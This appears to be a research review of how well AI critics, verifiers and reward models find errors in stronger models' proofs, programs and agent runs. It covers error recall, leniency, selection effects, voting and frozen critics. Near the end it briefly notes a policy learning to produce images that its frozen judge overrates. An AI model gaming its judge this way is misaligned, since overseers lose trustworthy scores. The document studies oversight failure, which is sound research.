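Newer critics are also misled by flawed arguments. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models verify model-written proofs for olympiad-level problems. When a verifier accepted a flawed proof, it had often either repeated the flawed reasoning as valid or filled the gap with its own argument without saying so. Both failures were common across the models.

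The critics were capable of finding many of these errors. The team had an AI agent search for prompts that would help the open model GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model found all but three of the errors across twelve prompts, and 108 with the strictest prompt alone. One prompt made use of the second habit by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

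These figures somewhat overstate performance because the agent tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs. Some prompts also wrongly flagged many correct proofs, up to 37% of them. The results still show that a critic can miss an error that it would recognize if it approached the proof differently.

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), a first-hand account of research with an AI system, describes a similar difficulty. A subtly wrong step, it says, "looks exactly like one that is right", so the mathematician checked every substantive claim by outside means, such as comparing results with independently known quantities, before building on it.

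### Harder to see or easier to believe?

A critic's recall can fall because the critic is less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, or because it has become more willing to accept any answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by keeping the wrong answers fixed and changing only the accompanying explanations. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about images, including charts and medical scans.

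On average, the judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 30% when they saw a plain justification, and 29% when they saw step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments were no better than plain ones at getting wrong answers accepted. An explanation taken from a different question made the judges more likely to reject, so the drop in rejections depended on support for the particular answer and not just on extra text.

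The share of correct answers that the judges rejected also fell, from 23% to about 12%. On average, their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones didn't clearly change, but they accepted answers more readily. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone would have hidden the much larger loss in error recall.

Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when shown an explanation. But on a separate set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted more wrong answers when shown one.

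In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found a similar shift in maths among 19 reward models, which score answers instead of criticizing them in words. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 let through more wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than from the 8-billion-parameter version. Iyengar then reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With this change, only 9 of the 19 let through more of the stronger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. The comparison covered only two Llama models, but it suggests that reward models give a stronger model's answers higher scores whether they are right or wrong.

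Greater leniency could also explain some of the fall in error recall that Zhou and colleagues measured. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of the weak policy's correct answers and 98% of the strong policy's, and that its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. Greater leniency alone would lower error recall from 68% to 38%. The rest of the fall, to 17%, would have to come from errors that are harder to distinguish from correct work.

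The distinction matters because leniency is easier to fix. A reward model's leniency can be corrected just by setting a new passing score for each policy. A critic that writes its findings in words has no passing score to adjust, so the closest substitute is a stricter prompt.

### What a stronger critic adds

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying solutions too, but how much better depended on the problem. On problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its own solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.

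On hard maths problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. The team attributes this to even the best solvers failing too often on these problems to be reliable judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their verification scores differed by about 10 points. A model that could solve a problem could still miss a subtle mistake in another model's solution.

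The team also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters that discard answers they judge wrong. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the model generating the answers got stronger, because both filters caught fewer errors. On reasoning problems in ordinary language, both caught fewer than half of the strongest model's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

Filtering with either verifier raised the accuracy of strong policies by at most about 10 points. Weaker policies gained more. On moderately easy maths problems, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trailed the 27-billion-parameter version by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

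The gains for strong policies are small partly because these policies make few errors, which leaves little to filter out. GPT-4o was also a strong verifier only in comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model. On hard maths problems, no model in the study was a much better solver than Qwen3-32B, one of the policies under review. The result therefore doesn't show that a critic much stronger than the policy would add little.

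Extended reasoning helped somewhat. The team repeated the test with two verifiers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Their recall also fell as policies got stronger, but to middling levels instead of very low ones. Unlike the other verifiers, they caught more errors on easier problems, so matching the problems matters even more when testing critics of this kind.

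The decline also appeared with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier and with two other prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem before judging the answer. But none of the 15 policies used extended reasoning, so the study does not show how well critics find errors in the answers of models that do.

### How past success lowers recall

Recall can fall even if the critic stays the same and no error becomes subtler. Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs contain errors the critic can detect, and another 5% contain errors it can't. The policy then trains on the critic's feedback and stops making 90% of the detectable errors.

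| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a visible error | 20% | 2% |
| Outputs with a hidden error | 5% | 5% |
| All outputs with an error | 25% | 7% |
| Critic's error recall | 80% | 29% |
| Escaped errors | 5% | 5% |

The critic used to catch 20 of every 25 errors and now catches 2 of every 7. Its recall fell because its feedback eliminated most of the errors it could catch. A user who fixes every error it flags is still left with 5, while a user who doesn't use the critic is left with 7 instead of 25.

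The same thing happens when errors vary in how hard they are to detect, as real errors do, instead of being either visible or hidden. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own probability, α, of getting past a verifier, so its chance of surviving *k* checks is α to the power *k*. After three checks, an error that passes half the time has a 12.5% chance of surviving, while one that passes 95% of the time has an 86% chance. As checks are added, the surviving errors are increasingly those that the verifier almost always accepts. The paper concludes that developers must test a verifier on the policy's own errors, because it may do very well on artificial errors but still miss the policy's.

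Selection could also have contributed to Zhou and colleagues' results, since a policy that checks its own work removes some of the errors a later verifier would have caught. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest this self-checking is why Qwen3 and DeepSeek's models gained so little from a separate round of self-verification.

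Matching the problems doesn't remove this kind of selection, because the selection acts on different attempts at the same problem. This selection would also reproduce the trend in surface errors. If a policy stops making careless mistakes, coherent mistakes make up a larger share of its wrong answers even if their number stays the same.

In a real-world parallel from code review, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which developers fixed later. All ten AI reviewers found a smaller share of the missed bugs than of the caught ones, by 15 to 23 percentage points. The best, Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed in its top five comments.

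Bugs that one reviewer misses thus seem to be harder for other reviewers to find too, even when the first is a person and the second a language model. But the team collected the two groups of bugs in different ways, so selection may not be the only difference between them.

Newer critics can find errors that older ones miss. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the escaped bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in 2026, found 36.4%. In the worked example, a new critic that could detect half of the hidden errors would raise recall from 29% to 64% and cut escaped errors to 2.5%.

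### From gross failures to near misses

Selection on its own lowers recall without increasing the number of escaped errors. Training can also create new hidden errors when it replaces an obvious mistake with a subtle one. For instance, a model that used to write a program that crashed immediately might, after training, write one that runs but mishandles a rare input.

If that happens to a third of the 18 outputs per 100 that lose a visible error in the example, 6 of them now have a hidden one. The total error rate falls from 25% to 13%, and the critic's recall falls to 15%, but escaped errors rise from 5% to 11% of outputs. A user who relies on the critic is now worse off, although the policy makes about half as many errors. Recall drops sharply in both versions of the example, so distinguishing them requires estimating the escaped errors with a better check than the critic.

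Results from code suggest that selection is not the only reason stronger models' errors are harder to find. Iyengar used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, as the verifier, and a much more thorough set of tests as the ground truth. Across 17 models, wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests far more often, with rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar found the same pattern on two other sets of programming exercises.

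GPT-4o would have to write about one-twentieth as many faulty programs as Vicuna-7B for the original tests to miss no more of them. Even if Vicuna-7B failed every time, GPT-4o could fail on only about 5% of attempts. Fluent writing can't explain this difference, because the tests run each program, and how convincing it looks doesn't affect the result. The stronger models' faulty programs must have been closer to correct, at least in the cases that the original tests covered.

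The kinds of bugs also change as we would expect from this account. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared studies of OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o and found that low-level bugs became less common in the stronger models, while errors of logic and meaning became more prominent.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well three language models could spot fabricated academic citations. All three did worst on the 90 fakes written by GPT-5.1, catching 66% to 73% of them. They caught at least 92% of the fakes that the researchers had designed to fool a checker. This shows that fakes written by a language model can be harder to spot than fakes designed to deceive, but it doesn't show that stronger models write more convincing fakes.

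*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) comes closer to comparing policies. For 200 questions to which GPT-4o had written flawed answers, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new answers with the same types of error. The judges' ranking stayed mostly the same, but their detection rates changed. A critic's recall on one policy's errors may therefore be a poor predictor of its recall on another's, even when both policies make the same kinds of mistake.

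## Can a weaker critic find a stronger model's errors?

Researchers can test weaker critics on leading models' errors only after finding those errors by other means. Pandit and colleagues used human experts to do this for their 2025 benchmark, Hard2Verify. They took 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the team kept 200 of them, with 1,860 steps in total. Most of the problems required a proof or another open-ended argument, so a critic couldn't just check the final answer against a memorized one.

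The 52 annotators, most of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled every step. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. A step counted as correct only if its calculations and logic were right and it stated and applied any outside theorem properly. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong, even if its own logic was sound.

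By this standard, 780 of the steps were wrong and only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the solutions, and four of those were correct throughout.

The team tested 29 critics. Of these, 23 were language models that wrote out their reasoning, and six were process reward models, which give each step a score without explaining it. The critics had three tasks:

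- **Judge each step** as correct or incorrect.
- **Judge the whole solution.** The team derived this verdict from the step labels, so flagging any step meant rejecting the solution.
- **Name the first wrong step**, or report that there is none.

The main score was balanced F1, which is low if a critic either misses many errors or rejects much correct work.

### Weak critics approve almost everything

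The table shows error recall on all three tasks for eight of the critics, along with the false alarm rate on single steps.

| Critic | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Flawed solutions rejected | First wrong step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 94% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% | 91% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% | 80% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57% | 7% | 77% | 40% |
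| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 7% | 58% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 20% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% | 16% | 1% |

The weak critics rarely marked a correct step as wrong. They scored badly because they marked nearly every step as correct, including most of the wrong ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The open model Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the gap.

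When judging whole solutions, some process reward models rejected many correct ones as well as flawed ones. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 96% of the flawed solutions and 82% of the correct ones, and it located the first wrong step in only 5% of the flawed solutions.

The critics that wrote out their reasoning ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard maths problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic may need a certain level of solving ability before it can verify at all. Model size predicted the ranking less well. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B caught more errors than Claude Sonnet 4 and far more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

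### Rejecting a proof and finding the mistake

GPT-5 scored much lower on naming the first wrong step than on judging whole solutions, mostly because its error recall dropped. It rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 63% of them.

The whole-solution task is easier because errors carry forward. A flawed solution had about five wrong steps on average, and a critic got credit for flagging any of them, or even for flagging a correct step. A critic can therefore miss the original mistake, object to a later step, and still reach the right verdict.

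Some of the drop comes from how the researchers asked the question. When they had critics label every step and took the first one labelled wrong, instead of asking for the first wrong step directly, GPT-5's balanced F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Several weaker critics did worse this way, including Seed-OSS-36B, which fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues think labelling every step forces a critic to look more closely, which helps only if it can judge a step well.

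### Why scores fell from an older benchmark

Critics did much better on ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark where the task is also to name the first wrong step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify.

It is tempting to blame the stronger policies, since ProcessBench used weak to medium models to write its solutions. But the two benchmarks differ in other ways too:

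- ProcessBench includes school-level problems, while all of Hard2Verify's come from competitions.
- About 10% of ProcessBench's problems are open-ended, compared with 78.5% of Hard2Verify's.
- Hard2Verify's annotators also marked a step wrong if it lacked sufficient support.

Open-ended proofs may be particularly hard for process reward models. Pandit and colleagues point out that these models estimate whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is valid.

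*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results that help separate these causes. With a basic prompt, Qwen3-8B identified the first wrong step in 55% of flawed solutions to ProcessBench's school-level problems and 54% of those to its hardest, olympiad-level set. On Hard2Verify its score was 13%, even though it could reason at length there but not on ProcessBench. Harder problems alone are therefore unlikely to explain this critic's lower score. The other possible causes are stronger models writing the solutions, open-ended proofs and stricter grading, and these results can't separate their effects. Difficulty mattered more for Llama 3.3 70B, whose recall fell from 69% to 29% within ProcessBench.

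Hard2Verify applies the same grading standard to solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model judged steps written by all three, and each caught errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest critic of the three, struggled to find errors in the other two models' solutions. Similarly, in the 2025 comparison of 15 models, critics caught fewer of the stronger models' errors.

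However, stronger models' errors were not always harder to catch. GPT-5 wrote fully correct solutions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Gemini's errors were the hardest for both models to catch. The comparison also did not use errors from the same problems for each model. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on nearly all of its problems, so its errors include some on easier problems.

### Does a critic need to match the policy?

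Pandit and colleagues also had the three policies check their own solutions. On a given problem, a model almost always labelled a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. This made them optimistic that critics "may not necessarily need to be as powerful as frontier generators".

The comparison is very easy to beat, because a critic that approves every step already scores the share of steps that are correct. Across the whole benchmark, that share was 58%. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 61% of steps correctly, even though it missed nine in ten errors. Each model also checked its own work, so the test included no critic weaker than the model it was checking.

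The weaker critics' results are better evidence, and they are mixed. Gpt-oss-20B rejected 77% of the flawed solutions and 10% of the correct ones, which could make it a useful filter. But it identified the first wrong step in only 40% of the flawed solutions, and most critics further down the ranking did worse.

More recent work gives the hope stronger support, at least for verdicts on whole proofs. Naik and colleagues compared small open models with frontier ones as judges of olympiad-level proofs, and average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the smaller models' miss rate on flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher, while their false alarm rate differed by only about one point. The smaller models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

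The team then combined twelve judgements from each small model, five from a general grading prompt and seven from specialized prompts, such as one for checking how the proof used theorems. A proof passed if the model approved it at least eight times. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The frontier models made only one judgement per proof, though, so the result shows that a small model can match a larger one by using more computation. The larger models might still be more accurate if they also combined twelve judgements.

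Among the larger models of 2026, a model that is better than another at proving is often no better at checking proofs. The table shows some of Kong and colleagues' results on proofs in university-level mathematics. "Error explained" means that the critic's reasons and the location it gave also matched the experts'.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with error explained | Valid proofs rejected |
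|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 64.5% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% |

GLM-5.2 was a weaker prover than Claude Opus 4.8 but caught far more invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 also rejected very few valid proofs, so it may have been more lenient rather than worse at finding errors. Recall was probably lower than it would be on a random sample of proofs, because the team removed proofs that a 35-billion-parameter verifier could judge easily.

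Experts don't always agree on how serious an error is, which limits how well any critic can score. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to six olympiad problems, and two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

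### Longer reasoning, more votes

Critics judged the steps in Hard2Verify better when they reasoned for longer. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, balanced F1 rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5 gained about nine points.

Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 short judgements hardly changed gpt-oss-20B's score as a critic. Pandit and colleagues had the model judge each solution repeatedly at its lowest reasoning setting and took the most common verdict on each step. They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so a critic gains more from thinking about each step than from making several rushed judgements.

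The voting rule may be a simpler explanation. Suppose a critic flags a certain error in 30% of its runs, independently each time. In nine runs, a majority will flag the error only 10% of the time, so majority voting makes the critic worse at catching it. If one flag is enough, the critic will catch the error 96% of the time, but it will also raise more false alarms. An unfounded objection that comes up in 5% of runs will appear at least once in nine runs 37% of the time.

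Later results fit this account. In their 2026 work on strictness, Zhou and colleagues found that a majority vote over eight runs raised Qwen3-8B's recall on Hard2Verify only from 18.0% to 18.8%, while the share of correct solutions it accepted rose from 79% to 92%. Voting removed objections that only a few runs raised, but it did not catch errors that most runs missed.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite rule on the same benchmark, counting a step as wrong if any of eight runs flagged it. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model in its series, then caught about 90% of the wrong steps. This is much higher than any critic's rate in the original study, although those critics had only one run each. The 2026 critic was also checking policies from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do against the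 best policies of its own time.

The team also tried to make proofs easier to check. A model first rewrote each proof as a set of short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then checked the modules one at a time. In one example, a proof showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but later used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The mismatch was easy to see once the two statements were side by side. On Hard2Verify, this method caught about as many wrong steps as the ordinary prompt but incorrectly flagged 28% fewer correct steps.

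Errors in research mathematics were harder to find. The team collected 100 papers whose human authors had later corrected a known error. Even with eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the errors with either method. The team also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs for problems from mathematicians' own research. Referees had found 24 errors in these proofs, and GPT-5.5 had to locate each error and correctly explain what was wrong. With an ordinary prompt, it found 54% of the errors in one run, and extra runs added almost nothing. When it checked the modules separately, it found 66% in one run and 71% with more. Repeating a check evidently helps only if the critic has some chance of noticing the error each time. However, the set of proofs is very small, so finding one more or one fewer of the 24 errors changes recall by about four percentage points.

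Leniency also explains part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues found a pattern in a critic's internal activity, just before it wrote about a step, that was related to whether it would approve that step. Shifting this pattern towards rejection cut Qwen3-8B's mistaken approvals on one part of ProcessBench by up to a third. The critic also began to explain the errors correctly. In one case, it had repeated a faulty sum, but after the shift it pointed out the mistake and gave the correct result. Like the prompts that Naik and colleagues found, this change showed that the small critic could already detect some of the errors it approved.

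### Better answers without finding the error

A weak critic may still be useful if its comments lead the policy to write a better answer. In *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, Pan, Phang and colleagues tested this on code by varying the strength of the models that wrote, criticized and revised each program. In some cases, feedback from weaker models was as effective as feedback from stronger ones. Feedback followed by revision consistently improved results on two sets of programming problems. On a third, it mainly helped the weaker policies.

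*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic trained to help another model, the policy, fix its programs. The critic commented on a program, the policy revised it, and the critic earned a reward if the new version passed all the tests. Both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers then paired the trained critic with GPT-4o, a stronger model. On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, GPT-4o solved 20.6% on its first attempt, compared with 7.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

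| Critic for GPT-4o's programs | Solved after one revision | Solved after five revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o itself | 21.0% | 20.6% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-Coder | 23.0% | 25.5% |

The trained critic helped GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Extra attempts alone can't account for the improvement, because GPT-4o got just as many with the other critics. Over five rounds, revision fixed 7.9% of all programs and broke 3.0%. The benefit was mostly limited to this benchmark. On another set of recent problems, the untrained critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one, and on a set of basic exercises neither made much difference.

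Xie and colleagues also compared untrained critics of different sizes, all of which could see the results of running the code. They concluded that critics less capable than the policy typically make results worse, but their figures don't clearly support this. Of the three pairings in which the critic was smaller than the policy, one lowered the number of solved problems by 9%, one left it unchanged and one raised it by 30%. Policies of this size solve few CodeContests problems, so a handful of programs could account for any of these changes.

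The reward in this training depends on whether the revised program works, not on whether the critic named a real bug, so a critic can do well by suggesting a different approach. There are signs that this happened. Programs revised with the trained critic's advice were less similar to the originals than programs revised after self-critique. The trained critic was better at telling passing programs from failing ones, but its average of two F1 scores rose only from 61 to 69. Across several subjects, it picked the better of two GPT-4o answers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

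*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) shows that a reviewer can improve a model's answers without correcting its errors. In one test, GPT-4o mini answered graduate-level science questions, and Gemini Flash reviewed and rewrote the answers, raising accuracy from 33% to 87%. But Gemini Flash scored 90% when it answered the questions without seeing a draft, and also when it received a dummy draft with no relevant content. It had solved the problems itself instead of correcting the drafts. On programming problems, an empty code template helped the reviewer more than the weaker model's attempt did.

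A weak critic is less able to solve the problem itself, but the stronger model might improve just by trying again. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of retrying with 13 open models, each of which played both student and teacher. Students had up to ten attempts at a problem. On olympiad-level maths, they gained 20.7 percentage points by retrying without feedback, 24.7 with their own feedback, and 36.9 with the best teacher for each student. Even with the best teacher, retrying alone could have produced more than half of the gain. The researchers picked the best teachers after seeing the results, which makes feedback look somewhat more useful than it would be in practice.

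When two teachers gave feedback to the same student, the weaker solver's feedback was more useful in 29% to 41% of comparable pairs, depending on the task. How much a student improved depended far more on the student than on the teacher.

These results are encouraging for weak critics as teachers, but the experiment did not test the task they do worst, which is deciding whether an answer contains an error. A program with access to the correct answer, or to the tests, ended the exchange as soon as the student was right, so the teachers were given only wrong answers. A model that would approve most flawed proofs on its own could still do well in this setup.

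## Do critics trained on weaker models' mistakes miss those of stronger models?

Most trained critics learn from examples of flawed outputs from older models or people. A common hypothesis is that this training goes out of date because stronger models make types of error that are not in the training data. The critic would then miss these errors, even though it could have learned to find them.

The last condition separates this hypothesis from the finding that nearly all critics do worse on stronger models' errors, whatever their training. If a critic misses new errors because they differ from its training examples, training it on fresh examples will restore its recall, but if the new errors are just harder, the critic needs more ability or more computation.

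A clean test would need:

- one trained critic that stays the same throughout
- one set of problems
- solutions to those problems from successive policies
- a control critic that starts from the same model and gets the same amount of training, but on the newest policy's solutions.

Suppose the old critic catches 70% of the old policy's errors and 45% of the new policy's. If the control critic catches 60% of the new policy's errors, 15 of the 25 percentage points lost come from the mismatch and 10 from harder errors. If the control critic also catches only 45%, newer training data won't help.

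No study appears to have fully tested this. The closest ones suggest that a mismatch between the model whose mistakes a critic was trained on and the model it checks reduces its recall somewhat, but probably less than subtler errors do.

### How an agent's failures change

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, looked for this problem while training AI agents to shop on a simulated website (WebShop), do household chores (ALFWorld), run science experiments (SciWorld) and search for answers to questions (DeepSearch). The agents were built on two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are tiny by the standards of late 2026.

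In a method called ECHO, the policy attempts a task and an outside scorer grades the attempt from 0 to 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The policy then retries the task once with each critique. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the retries that scored best, and the critic towards the critiques that led to the largest improvements.

If *b* is the score before the critique and *a* the score after it, the critic's reward is

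ln[(1 − *b* + η) / (1 − *a* + η)],

where η is a small constant, set to 0.1. This formula gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Without this weighting, the critic would have little reason to look for the last small flaws in a nearly perfect attempt. When Li and colleagues rewarded the plain difference in score instead, the 4B policy's result fell from 90.0 to 86.7 on WebShop and from 82.9 to 78.6 on SciWorld.

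To see whether errors change as a policy improves, the researchers collected the 4B policy's failures on the same test tasks early, midway and late in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of each failure, and the researchers plotted the diagnoses, placing similar ones close together. In WebShop and DeepSearch, the failures formed fairly compact clusters that moved substantially between the early and late phases. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, they were more scattered and overlapped between phases, but most still shifted.

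This supports the claim that a better policy makes different errors, though some of the shift may reflect differences in the tasks rather than in how the agents went wrong. An early policy fails many easy tasks that a later one completes, so the two sets of failures come partly from different tasks.

Li and colleagues then repeated the training with a critic that never updated. The table shows the policies' final scores.

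| Policy | Critic | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Frozen | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Updated | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Updated | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

The updated critic gave the best result in every setting. On SciWorld, both policies did much worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues suspect that the frozen critic gave redundant or irrelevant advice, which the policies followed too closely. On ALFWorld, the 4B policy did slightly worse with the frozen critic than with no critic, but the 7B policy did better.

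However, the frozen critic had probably never been trained as a critic. Each critic starts from the same general-purpose model as the policy, and the paper describes no critic training before joint training begins. When Qwen3-4B attempted the tasks itself without training, it scored 4.5 on SciWorld and 0.3 on ALFWorld, so its advice may have been poor from the first step. The ablation therefore can't separate the effects of staleness from those of lack of training. Researchers could separate them by training the critic alongside the policy for half of the run and then freezing it.

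The training curves don't rule out either explanation. On WebShop, the policy trained with the frozen critic did well at first and slowed down later, as we would expect if the critic had become stale. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the updated critic's advantage over no critic appeared mainly in the middle and late stages of training. Li and colleagues attribute this delay to the time the critic needed to learn to give useful advice.

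*RL Tango* (2025), an earlier study of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, supports lack of training as the explanation. The researchers froze the verifier and measured its accuracy directly while the policy trained. The verifier's F1 score shifted only slightly, but the policy still finished behind the baseline. The paper attributes this to feedback that was inaccurate from the start.

ECHO's updated critic did adapt its advice. On SciWorld, the share of its critiques that an outside model classed as general guidance fell from 69% early in training to 12% late in training, while the share classed as identifying precise errors rose from 10% to 47%. Its critiques also stayed useful on WebShop. Early in training, a retry with a critique gained 5.7 points more than a retry without one, and late in training the difference was 7.3 points. The same measurements for a frozen critic would test staleness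 better than the final scores do.

Even then, the experiment would provide little evidence about error recall. ECHO's critic is given the official score, so it doesn't have to work out whether the attempt fell short. It is also instructed to give one or two high-level suggestions that don't refer to specific passages.

### Critics that train first and freeze later

Other experiments froze a critic after training it, and its feedback remained useful. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) started with a policy that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Further training with feedback from a frozen verifier raised the share of hard problems it solved on the first attempt from 36.7% to 47.7%. But in a related comparison, a policy that learned from its own feedback did nearly as well, at 29.8% against 31.2%, so the verifier may account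 for little of the improvement.

In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a frozen critic supplied all the rewards for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 policy. The policy generally kept improving with more training on two machine-learning tasks. This suggests that a frozen critic can stay useful for some time as the policy improves, but the results don't show how the critic's recall changed or how far the policy's outputs had moved from those the critic was trained on.

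The clearest sign of staleness comes from image generation. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) compared a frozen judge's scores with those of an outside panel and found that their agreement fell sharply as the policy moved away from its starting point. Mismatch between the judge's training data and the policy's outputs may not be the only cause. A policy trained on a judge's scores can learn to produce images that the judge overrates, even if the judge's training data matched the policy's outputs well.

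### From weak programmers to strong ones

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) directly tested whether code verifiers transfer from weaker models to stronger ones. They trained verifiers on programs by the smaller members of four model families, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and tested them on programs by larger members, such as the 70-billion-parameter version.

Each question gave the verifier a competitive programming problem and two to five programs written by the same model. Exactly one program was fully correct, and the verifier had to pick it without running any code. In the training data, the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. A separate test set contained near misses, which were programs by the weak models that passed 70% to 90% of the tests. The table shows how often the best verifier of each size picked the correct program. Random guessing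 would be correct 32% of the time.

| Verifier size (parameters) | Weak models, clear errors | Strong models, clear errors | Weak models, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |

Verifiers lost 3 to 8 points in the switch to stronger programmers and 9 to 22 points in the switch to near misses. Longer reasoning reduced the loss from stronger programmers. The 14-billion-parameter verifier lost 8.5 points when training limited its reasoning to about 8,000 tokens, and 4.4 points when the limit was 16,000.

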